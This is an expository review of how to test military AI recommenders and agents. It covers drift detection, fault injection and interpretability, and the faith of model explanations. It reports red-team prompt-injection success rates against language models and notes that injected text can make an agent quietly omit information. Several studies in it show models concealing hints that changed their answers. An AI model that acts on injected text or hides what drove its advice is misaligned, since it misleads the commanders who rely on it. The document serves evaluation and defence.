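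Attackers succeeded at least once against all 13 models. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about eight attempts against Gemini and about 140 against Claude. They weren't independent, since participants learned from their failures and a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. An enemy who can post thousands of messages where an agent will read them might need only a 0.5% success rate.

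The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, so participants would probably have found more if it had run longer.

Dziemian and colleagues' threat model favored attackers in some respects. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An enemy would have to find this out or guess. But participants controlled only one piece of text and couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and all are now at least a generation old.

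Training against an adapting attacker seems to help. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and the defender became steadily better at resisting attacks held out of its training. It improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that didn't learn. The defender in the Go experiments also improved over nine rounds but still lost to a new attacker, so an armed force should have a new red team attack the model after such training.

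Hostile text can also make the agent omit information, which staff are unlikely to notice. Testers should therefore compare what the agent reports with and without the hostile text, as well as look for strange proposals.

*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, a US Army plan for agents that watch its networks and respond to intruders automatically. An Army official worried that the agents would give intruders more to attack: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

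### The SABER programme

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on military AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can look inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA set up SABER to find out which attacks work in the field. The two-year programme is to build a red team that combines physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific attacks. The team will spend nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine trying to make a drone fail its missions.

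SABER's measure of success includes the effort behind an attack as well as the damage. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so they can be added to P. The weights a, b and c sum to one. A low P means a damaging attack, so R is high when attacks are damaging, quick and cheap.

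Counting effort is useful, but a single number can hide what a commander needs to know. With equal weights, a slow, expensive attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to a quarter (P = 0.25, T = C = 0.5) scores R = 2.4, while a quick, cheap attack that leaves it at three-quarters of its speed (P = 0.75, T = C = 0.1) scores about 3.2. A commander about to send the vehicle through an ambush site might worry more about the first attack, so test reports should give P, T and C separately.

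DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out a sensible threat model. The red team will work at four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". It has no fixed limit on computing power, but DARPA will measure how much it uses. The exercises will include poisoned data and test how easily defenders can detect the attacks.

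SABER concentrates on models that classify sensor data, and excludes language models and cyberattacks on command posts. Its methods may help to test the vision model at the start of a targeting chain, but the programme does not cover planning agents built on language models, and neither does the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101.

SABER is also at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA doesn't appear to have published success rates yet, so the best public figures on attacks still come from games and civilian software.

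### What a commander should receive

A commander doesn't need the details of each attack, and a report that contained them would be a gift to the enemy if it leaked. The commander does need enough to judge how hard the testers tried and what is still wrong. A summary for an imaginary planning agent might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumed opponent | Can rent the same language model and plant documents, but can't enter the network |
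| Attacks tried | Decoys, false reports and hostile text, separately and in pairs; no poisoned training data |
| Effort spent | Six testers for four weeks; 3,000 attempts, adapted after each result |
| Failures found | 12 weaknesses, two of them grave; the first took nine hours to find |
| Repairs retested | Developers repaired ten; new attacks defeated three of the repairs |
| Remaining exposure | Five open weaknesses, one of them grave: planted documents can hide an enemy unit from the summary |

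The last row should lead to an instruction, such as one telling an analyst to check the original reports for missing units before anyone approves a plan. The second row also matters because it shows that the testers have no evidence about poisoned data.

Retesting should include new attacks on each repair, since a repair that stops only the original attack may give little protection. It should also include ordinary scenarios, because a recommender trained to ignore most reports will rarely be misled by false ones but will miss real attacks.

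The summary should also include the conditions under which it stops being valid. For uncertainty that testing can't remove, Richard and colleagues recommend that armed forces set expiry conditions and make a named person responsible. Here, those conditions could include replacing the agent's language model or losing a terminal to the enemy. They also note that an agent with a memory can change without any update. If it stores a hostile document one week, the attack may take effect the next.

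### When a red team finds nothing

Sceptics reasonably object that a failure to find an attack proves little. The rule of three doesn't apply to a red team's results, because its attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy might do. A thousand failed attacks may only show that the testers didn't think of one that works. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, including ones where the fixed attacks had all failed.

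An armed force can still learn something about how good its red team is by having developers plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the system without telling the testers. If the team finds only three of them, its failure to find any unplanted weaknesses is very weak evidence that the system has none.

Two red teams can also work separately and compare their lists to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the weaknesses on the first team's list. If it has also found about half of all weaknesses, there are about 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other as well.

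Red-teaming can also show roughly how much effort an attack would take. If a skilled team with full access needs six months to fool a recommender, a small militia probably won't manage it in a week, though a major power might.

Where the remaining risk is too high, designers can limit what a deceived system can do. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system against a stated rule. Engineers might prove, for instance, that the software around a language model never forwards a strike proposal without checking it against the list of protected sites, whatever the model has read. The proof would hold against attacks that no red team had thought of, but it wouldn't show that the list was correct.

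Enemies deceive people as well. In 1944, dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents helped convince German commanders that the main Allied landing would come near Calais. Red teams should try the same deceptions on a staff working without the recommender. If decoys mislead the staff as often as they mislead the software, the software's errors are a weak reason to reject it. Even then, the software carries an extra risk, because a deception that works on one copy will probably work on every copy.

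## Testing for sudden changes and unexpected failures

A recommender can also start to fail when nobody is attacking it, because the war or the system itself has changed. Engineers often call all such changes "drift", but different kinds need different tests.

Gradual drift is a slow change in the situations a system encounters. Over a winter, an enemy might space its supply trucks a little further apart each week, until a model that recognises convoys partly by their spacing misses most of them, even though no single day looks unusual. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* that slow changes often cause significant losses of accuracy that nobody notices.

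A sudden distribution shift happens from one day to the next. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the 1999 Kosovo War, when Serbian missiles and guns forced NATO aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate. A vision model trained on low-altitude pictures would then have had to work with very different ones. Testers could have prepared for this, since high-altitude pictures are a familiar condition.

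A novel situation is one the test designers had not imagined. *NovPhy* (2023) gives the definition used in a DARPA research programme, which is a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in a system's model of the world. In 1960, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was assumed to be beyond the reach of such missiles. Planning software built on that assumption would have kept proposing the same route.

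The system itself can also change, such as when a vendor updates the model, a satellite feed drops out, or an agent's memory grows. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensors' observations, without marking which is which. After a month, the relieving officer can't tell whether a drone detected a "tanker" on the screen or the agent inferred it.

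The right answer can change even when the inputs look the same. Suppose the enemy starts parking dummy launchers beside the road and hiding the real ones in barns. The drone pictures look much as they did last week, but a launcher beside the road is now usually a decoy. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and software that only checks for unusual inputs will miss it.

### Changing the situation mid-run

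To test for sudden change, testers can give a staff and its recommender a long series of problems and change something partway through without telling anyone. For example, in a series of 200 strike problems, the range of the enemy's missiles might increase from 50 to 60 kilometres at problem 81. Everything else stays the same, so testers can attribute any fall in performance to the longer range. They repeat the test with the change at different points. In some series they change nothing, so that the staff can't be sure a surprise is coming and testers can count false alarms.

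The results might look like this:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in performance | Success rate before the change, compared with the rate just after it | From 95% to 60% |
| Time to notice | Problems between the change and the first correct warning | Staff: 14; system: never |
| Advice meanwhile | Wrong recommendations before anyone notices, and how serious they are | 6, two of which would have lost aircraft |
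| Time to recover | Problems until success returns to an agreed level | 45, to reach 90% |
| Withholding | How often the system declines to advise when it should, and when it shouldn't | 20% and 3% |

The average over the whole series would be about 85%, which could equally describe a system that was mediocre throughout and never failed badly.

Testers need two figures to measure withholding because a system that always withholds would score perfectly on the first. They also have to decide how much withholding is worth. In a simulated air attack, Chadwick and colleagues give an agent 1 point for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting and 0 for failing. An agent that destroys the target 40% of the time and otherwise loses aircraft would average 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get by always aborting. That ranking seems right if the target is an ammunition store, but a commander might accept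 those odds to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city. The commander should therefore set the value of withholding before the test.

Warnings can also be too frequent. If the software assumes a missile can fly at most 50 kilometres and it flies 51, the assumption is false but the difference rarely matters. Staff will soon ignore a system that reports every such difference.

### How long an alarm takes

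Nobody knows in advance when a change will come once a system is in service, so software has to detect it from the results. A standard tool is the cumulative-sum alarm, which E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises with each wrong recommendation, falls by a smaller amount with each right one, and never drops below zero.

Suppose a recommender's success rate falls from 95% to 70%. A wrong recommendation is now six times as likely as before (0.30 / 0.05), so each one adds ln 6, or about 1.792, to the total. A right one is somewhat less likely than before (0.70 / 0.95), so each one subtracts about 0.305. To keep false alarms to at most about one per 1,000 cases, engineers set the alarm to go off when the total reaches ln 1,000, or about 6.91. Four wrong recommendations in a row would be enough. After the change, the average gain per case is

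0.30 × 1.792 − 0.70 × 0.305 ≈ 0.324

and the expected delay is

6.91 / 0.324 ≈ 21 scored recommendations, of which about six are wrong.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the general formula. The delay is roughly the logarithm of the average interval between false alarms, divided by the information each case provides about the change. For long intervals, no other alarm with the same false-alarm rate can detect the change much sooner from the same data. Accepting one false alarm per 100 cases instead of one per 1,000 would shorten the delay only from 21 cases to 14.

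Smaller falls take far longer to detect. If success drops from 95% to 90%, even an alarm designed for that drop needs about 330 cases to detect it, of which about 33 are wrong. The alarm designed for a fall to 70% is poorly suited to detecting this smaller drop, because its total tends to sink back towards zero while success stays above about 85%. An armed force worried about gradual drift should therefore run several alarms, each designed for a different size of fall.

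These figures assume that somebody scores each recommendation immediately. In war, it may take three days to learn whether a strike hit a launcher or a decoy. A headquarters that receives 40 recommendations a day would have received about 140 by the time the alarm went off, including about 42 wrong ones. If it learned the outcome of only one recommendation in five, it would need about 105 recommendations to get 21 scores, even without a delay.

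*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) describes a simulation built from survey data on mental health in technology jobs. An alarm went off soon after a change when it received outcomes immediately, but when outcomes arrived late, it did not go off before the simulation ended. Monitors that watched only the inputs missed the change.

Lafrance and colleagues propose looking for such weaknesses before deployment. They simulate how the data arise, weaken one relationship in small steps, and record the point at which performance falls below a set limit. For a recommender, testers might gradually weaken the link between a truck's distance from a fuel depot and the chance that it carries fuel. If performance becomes unacceptable once the link is 35% weaker, analysts know to watch for a change of that size. The method covers only relationships that testers thought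 to include in the simulation.

There may never be an agreed outcome against which to judge a plan or forecast. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that people may still dispute afterwards whether an assessment of the enemy's intentions was right. Pfaff proposes that staffs check in every decision cycle whether the system's picture and reasoning still fit the situation. This is sensible, but the check has no known false-alarm rate, and a staff that shares the system's outdated assumptions will not notice that they no longer fit.

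### Noticing a change without outcomes

Recent research tries to detect model failures when few or no outcomes are known. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models and is meant to raise an alarm when performance deteriorates, but not when a change is harmless. Its mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change, and an enemy could cause changes that violate them.

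Another approach monitors the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its average confidence is also 95%. Then the situation changes, and it is right only 70% of the time. If its average confidence also falls to 70%, software can raise an alarm without any outcome data. If it stays at 95%, software that relies on it will miss the change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that monitoring without outcomes depends on assumptions about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and typically needs many samples. Its method therefore combines estimated outcomes with a small number of real ones.

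No public test appears to show whether a fielded military recommender's stated confidence falls when it should. Testers could find out with little extra effort by recording confidence as well as success in every mid-run test.

Real outcomes are hard to obtain, so a headquarters has to choose which recommendations to check. Koebler and colleagues' method estimates the uncertainty in its measure of current performance and uses that to determine when true answers are needed. A brigade that can spare a drone for ten checks a day might choose seven with this method and three at random, in case the method is wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low.

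Detecting when a language model starts inventing things is also hard. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 generated texts, with an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). When the best detectors caught an invention, they reacted within 11 to 13 tokens, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the inventions. An officer reading an AI-written summary shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the summary is true.

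### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

The largest set of tests with mid-run changes so far came from a DARPA programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) said that AI had mastered games with rigid rules but adapted poorly to the changing conditions that troops face. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked. Ten teams built AI agents, and six others devised surprises for them. DARPA kept the two groups apart so that the agents' designers couldn't prepare for particular surprises. The agents played games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and at some point in each trial the game changed without warning.

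SAIL-ON measured how often an agent reported a change after it had happened and not before, how long this took, and how often the agent raised a false alarm. It also measured how well the agent coped:

novelty reaction performance = the agent's performance after the change / a baseline agent's performance before it

The baseline was a strong agent with no way to handle novelty. If it won 80% of games before the change and the new agent won 60% afterwards, the new agent's score was 0.75 (60 divided by 80). The evaluators calculated this score for all the games after the change and separately for the first tenth of them. The early score matters most to a commander, because a headquarters may not survive long enough to benefit if the agent recovers later.

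An agent's ability to detect a change did not always match its ability to cope with it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that a Monopoly agent playing against three opponents won 76% of its games before any change. After one difficult kind of change, its detection score was 48% but it won only 29% of games, little better than the 25% expected if all four players were equal. After another, its detection score was only 32% but it won 82%. A test that measured only detection would have wrongly ranked the first result above the second. Holder and colleagues explain that an agent can be resilient to a change if its method doesn't depend on the details that changed.

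The programme also included a military simulation. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, tested an agent called HYDRA that planned air attacks on a radar station defended by missiles. After each battle, HYDRA compared what its plan had predicted with what had happened. If the gap was large, it searched for a small change in its assumptions that would explain the gap. In the more detailed of two simulators, it got these results after four kinds of change:

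| Change | Change detected | Target destroyed | Aircraft survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer enemy missile range | 100% | 9% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 71% | 100% |
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 5% | 100% |

The 5% result counts as a success because the right decision was to abort. A version of HYDRA that could not adapt hit the protected site every time. The 9% result is a failure, since HYDRA always detected that something was wrong but seldom found a plan that worked. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target every time after the same increase in missile range, though only half the aircraft survived. Anyone who had seen only the simpler simulator's results would have greatly overestimated HYDRA's ability to recover.

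HYDRA sometimes responded correctly to a change it had misidentified. When new enemy fighters appeared, it could infer that the missiles' range had increased and choose a new route that happened to avoid the fighters as well.

The researchers had chosen by hand which assumptions HYDRA could revise. The list included missile range, target toughness, weather zones and protected sites, the same things that changed in the table. HYDRA wasn't told which change was coming, but its designers had built in a way to represent each one. It might still have detected a change that wasn't on the list, because its losses would have differed from its predictions, but it could not have explained the change correctly.

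SAIL-ON ended in 2023, before armed forces began to adopt agents built on language models, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current recommenders would perform. Its test design is still useful. Richard and colleagues cite newer benchmarks that change the user's goal mid-conversation, where agents with high overall success may recover slowly or badly from the change.

### Breaking parts on purpose

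Changes inside a system are the easiest to test because testers can cause them. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system and watch what happens. Each fault can produce a visible failure or plausible wrong advice:

| Fault | Visible failure | Plausible wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a drone feed | The system reports that it has no video of the valley | It treats the valley as empty and sends a convoy through |
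| Delay position reports by an hour | It shows the age of each report and withholds the strike | It proposes a strike where the truck used to be |
| Make two sensors contradict each other | It shows both positions and asks for a check | It averages them and places the launcher in a field in between |
| Crash the ammunition database | It can't produce a plan | It plans with last night's stocks |

A visible failure delays staff, but they know that they need another source or method. They get no such warning when advice is wrong but plausible. Chadwick and colleagues similarly distinguish a broken sensor that sends an aircraft no data from one that sends it false data.

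Testers should count how often a system stops separately from how often it gives wrong advice. Suppose they inject 100 faults into each of two versions of a planner. Version A stops 30 times and gives wrong advice 5 times. Version B fills gaps with the last known values, so it stops only 4 times but gives wrong advice 20 times. Version B is more dangerous, even though it fails less often overall and will seem more dependable in a demonstration.

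Testers should inject faults at each handover in a chain of agents and record how far the faults spread. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible each time another agent passes it on. A doubtful sighting may reach the commander as a confirmed one. Testers should also restore what they broke, because recovery can cause new failures. When a radio link returns after an hour, for example, the system may receive a backlog of old reports and treat them as new.

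### When test evidence expires

Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready" through retraining or drift. Armed forces usually retest when someone declares a software change, which misses changes in an agent's memory or in the enemy.

The criteria for new testing that the Department of Defense manual requires could therefore take the form of a list of events, each with a minimum retest:

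| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, even if the vendor calls it a minor update | All scenarios, with new mid-run changes and new red-team attacks |
| New data source, tool or standing instruction | Scenarios that use it, and faults injected where it connects |
| New theatre, enemy weapon or rules of engagement | New scenarios that include it |
| Alarm from monitoring | Experts score recent cases by hand, then test more widely if they confirm a fall |
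| A month of accumulated memory | Comparison with a copy that lacks that memory |

Model changes will be common because the Pentagon's rules require it to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. To reduce retesting, armed forces could borrow from medical device regulation, where a plan agreed in advance allows a limited range of later modifications. New map data might qualify, but a new language model should not. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest.

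To monitor changes in behaviour, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly comparing its outputs with the fielded system's on a sample of live inputs. Testers first need to know how often the frozen copy's own outputs differ between runs on the same input. If they differ on 8% of inputs, and the fielded system's outputs differ from the frozen copy's on 9%, the gap probably needs no explanation. If the fielded system's outputs differ on 25%, testers should find out why. They can run the fielded system with and without its memory to see whether the memory is responsible.

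Comparing the system with a frozen copy of itself can't reveal that the world has changed, because both versions may go wrong together. Scored outcomes can reveal such a change, but slowly. Some monitors also keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, so they may miss a slow decline. To guard against this, testers can compare the system's current results with its original test results as well as last week's.

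When monitoring finds a serious fault, staff may need to return to an earlier version, though it may be no better if the enemy caused the failure by changing tactics. The earlier version has to be installed, compatible with current data feeds and familiar to the staff, so testers should time the switch in an exercise. An agent's memory complicates the switch. Restoring Monday's memory on Friday loses four days of observations, but keeping Friday's memory may preserve the fault. Other agents may also have copied false information before anyone corrected it. To test for this, testers can plant a false report, let it spread for a day, then order a correction and count how many plans still depend on the false report.

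### Testing for the unforeseen

No test scenario can be wholly unforeseen, because somebody has to write it. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are ones that nobody has yet considered. Scenarios written by outsiders can still surprise the people who built and use the system, and they are worth running because developers often don't know which assumptions they have made.

Failures in such tests are strong evidence, more so than successes. In the simulation that Chadwick and colleagues describe, the enemy's missile range increased, and the agent kept sending aircraft to be shot down without recognising that anything had changed. A system that does this will probably make similar mistakes when other weapons outperform its records. But a recommender that copes with 18 of 20 invented surprises won't necessarily cope with 90% of the surprises in the next war, because those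 may be much harder. SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. It is safer to give the same surprises to two systems, or to a staff with and without the recommender, and compare the results.

Holder and colleagues admit that keeping the surprises secret made it difficult for other researchers to verify SAIL-ON's results. Each scenario can be a surprise only once, so an armed force needs a regular supply of new ones from people who don't share the developers' assumptions, such as officers from an allied army.

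Testers could check how well scenario writers anticipate surprises by giving them only material from before a war they know little about, then counting how many of that war's surprises they think of. If they think of three in ten, their scenarios for the next war will probably miss most of its surprises.

Testers can partly get around this limit, without guessing what the next surprise will be, by checking for reactions that would be right in almost any surprise. A recommender should report when events no longer match its predictions, and it should stop proposing an action that has just failed twice for no known reason.

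## Whether users can interpret the recommendations

A recommender won't always report its own failures, so staff need to foresee some of them. A system is interpretable if its users can tell why it made a recommendation and predict when it will go wrong. Three other properties often pass for this one. A system is transparent if people can inspect its workings, explained if it supplies reasons with its output, and predictable if users can foresee what it will recommend. (The Department of Defense manual defines interpretability only as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions.)

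Suppose a recommender labels a truck beside a warehouse as a missile launcher and proposes a rocket strike on it. It based the label on the deep tracks behind the truck, because the launchers in its training pictures were heavy and left deep tracks in snow.

- **Transparent only.** The vendor hands over the code and all 27 billion numbers in the network. An analyst can look up any of them and still not know why this truck is on the list.
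- **Explained only.** The summary cites the truck's length and raised rear section. Staff now have a reason, but it isn't the real one.
- **Predictable only.** A sergeant notices that the system flags nearly every truck near a warehouse, and can foresee tomorrow's list. She doesn't know that loaded trucks leave deep tracks, so she can't tell what will happen when the snow melts.
- **Interpretable without the rest.** An analyst who has never seen the code tries the system on hundreds of pictures and learns that it relies on tracks. He can't foresee the exact order of tomorrow's list, but he expects false alarms from grain lorries and missed launchers on concrete.

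Some direct evidence suggests that access to a model's workings doesn't make its behaviour predictable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated odd behaviour in language models by editing prompts and rerunning them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 tries.

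They then asked another AI model to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. Three tools that read the first model's internal activity did not improve the predictions, although similar tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Human analysts might benefit more from such tools, but an armed force would have to test that.

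### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two hypothetical programs each get 90 of 100 recommendations right. All ten of Program A's errors are among the 20 recommendations based on position reports more than an hour old. Program B's errors follow no known pattern. Staff have time to check 20 recommendations by hand, and checking a recommendation always reveals whether it is wrong. With Program A, they check the 20 based on old reports and catch all ten errors. With Program B, they have to pick 20 at random and catch about two. Although the programs are equally accurate, staff end up acting on about eight wrong recommendations from B and none from A.

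This advantage depends on what users have learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's mental model as a rule, learned through experience, for which cases to trust the AI with. An update can improve the software but make that rule wrong. If a new version of Program A makes only seven errors, all with fresh reports, staff who still check only the old reports will catch none of them. Accuracy after review will then fall from 100% to 93%, even though the software's own accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%. Armed forces should therefore retest users as well as the system after an update.

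### Tests that users can fail

An officer's own opinion of how well they understand a recommender is weak evidence. These four tasks have answers that testers can check:

| Task for the officer | How testers score it | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next recommendation | Run the system and compare | Always predict that the advice will stay the same |
| Name a change in the facts that would reverse it | Make the change and rerun the system | Name an enormous change |
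| Pick out the wrong recommendations in a mixed set | Compare with the agreed standard of correctness | Know the terrain better than the system does |
| State where the system is weak | Compare with its test results for each condition | Recite the manual |

Testers can counter most of these shortcuts. They can choose prediction questions so that the advice changes in half of them, give credit only for small changes in the facts, and include a comparison group of officers who know the terrain but have never used the system. For the last task, they can ask about specific cases that the manual doesn't mention. CSET recommends a qualifying exam for operators involved in lethal operations, and these tasks could form part of it.

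Researchers call the prediction task counterfactual simulatability. As *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines it, a person sees a model's answer and explanation, then infers what the model would do with a different input or reports that they can't tell. A good explanation should support inferences about the model's behavior on many other inputs, and those inferences should be right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the explanation's effect by collecting predictions without it and then with it.

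Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this two-stage test to 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That difference is 14 correct predictions in 700 and may be due to chance. When a question overturned an assumption behind the original one, people predicted the answer correctly 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A staff that has just learned of a new enemy missile faces a similar question. Hong and Roth also had a language model do the task, and it matched the people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so testers can't save money by replacing the officers with software.

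An officer who asks a recommender what would change its advice may not learn how small a change would be enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on this kind of question. In one task, a model predicted whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then named a change that would reverse its prediction. The changes worked 97% of the time on average, but they were usually far larger than necessary. In a similar task with house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the biggest house available. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the changes proposed in the income task worked only 36% of the time.

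A recommender that behaved the same way might generate the explanation that it would cancel a strike if a thousand civilians were nearby, which is true but doesn't tell a commander how few would be enough. When asked for the smallest number, it might give ten, then still propose the strike when ten civilians were present.

Those models are old, and larger models seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) compared ten models from two families and found that with each doubling in size, a model's proposed edit reversed its own decision about 12 percentage points more often. But when the models had to identify the key reason first, their edits matched human reasoning better and reversed the decision less often, which made the explanations more convincing but less accurate.

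A safer way to learn whether a fact affects a recommendation is to change the fact and run the system again. The automated investigations by Karvonen and colleagues made 5 to 15 edits each and cost roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. Testing a military scenario would cost more, but a test team could still find out which changes reverse each of thousands of recommendations and use the results to grade the officers' examination.

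### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the decision. Nobody can read this directly from a language model, so researchers add one fact to the input and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the fact. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the story reads "secretly stayed late" and the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

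For a recommender, testers could add the line "Colonel Harris thinks this is a launcher" to 100 target files and compare the results with the same files without it. They might find this:

| | Explanation mentions the colonel | Explanation doesn't mention the colonel |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed | 30 | 10 |
| Recommendation stayed the same | 15 | 45 |

The ten cases at the top right are the most worrying, because the colonel's opinion changed the advice and staff would never know. The 15 at the bottom left matter too, since a system that mentioned the colonel every time would never conceal the influence but would give staff no idea when it mattered. The correlation between the two properties takes account of both kinds of error:

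(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 means the explanations mention the added fact exactly when it matters, and a score of 0 means the mentions carry no information about whether it matters.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, rewarding agreement between the added text that influenced their decisions and the added text their explanations mentioned. The models' scores on this measure rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, if at all, to a different kind of added text. In a separate experiment, models learned to predict which additions would change their decisions but still tended to leave those additions out of their explanations.

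Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Young planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and measured how often each model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, the overall rate was 53.9%. If a recommender behaved the same way, it would fail to acknowledge a commander's hunch in nearly half the cases where the hunch had changed its recommendation, and the commander would mistake that recommendation for independent confirmation.

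By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their written reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, which are what a busy officer will read. These rates depend partly on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a buyer shouldn't give much weight to a five-point difference between vendors.

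*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial hints planted in them. Reasoning models were unfaithful less often than other models, but still sometimes were.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation is only useful to a commander if it leads to better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made many researchers doubt that explanations do this. In the study, people did three kinds of task with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

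Joint accuracy can rise even when an officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who watch for cyberattacks on drones, records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. It measures how often they drop a wrong judgement for right advice, and how often they keep a right judgement against wrong advice. Suppose that, for an officer tested this way, explanations raise the first rate from 60% to 80% and lower the second from 60% to 40%. The officer now follows the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the test has 40 cases where the AI could correct the officer and 20 where it could mislead them, the officer gains eight right answers and loses four, so joint accuracy rises.

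*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations, and notes that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust.

Two recent meta-analyses suggest that adding explanations to AI advice improves performance only slightly on average. One of them, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled experiments on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. They outperformed people given the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 54th percentile. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over advice alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

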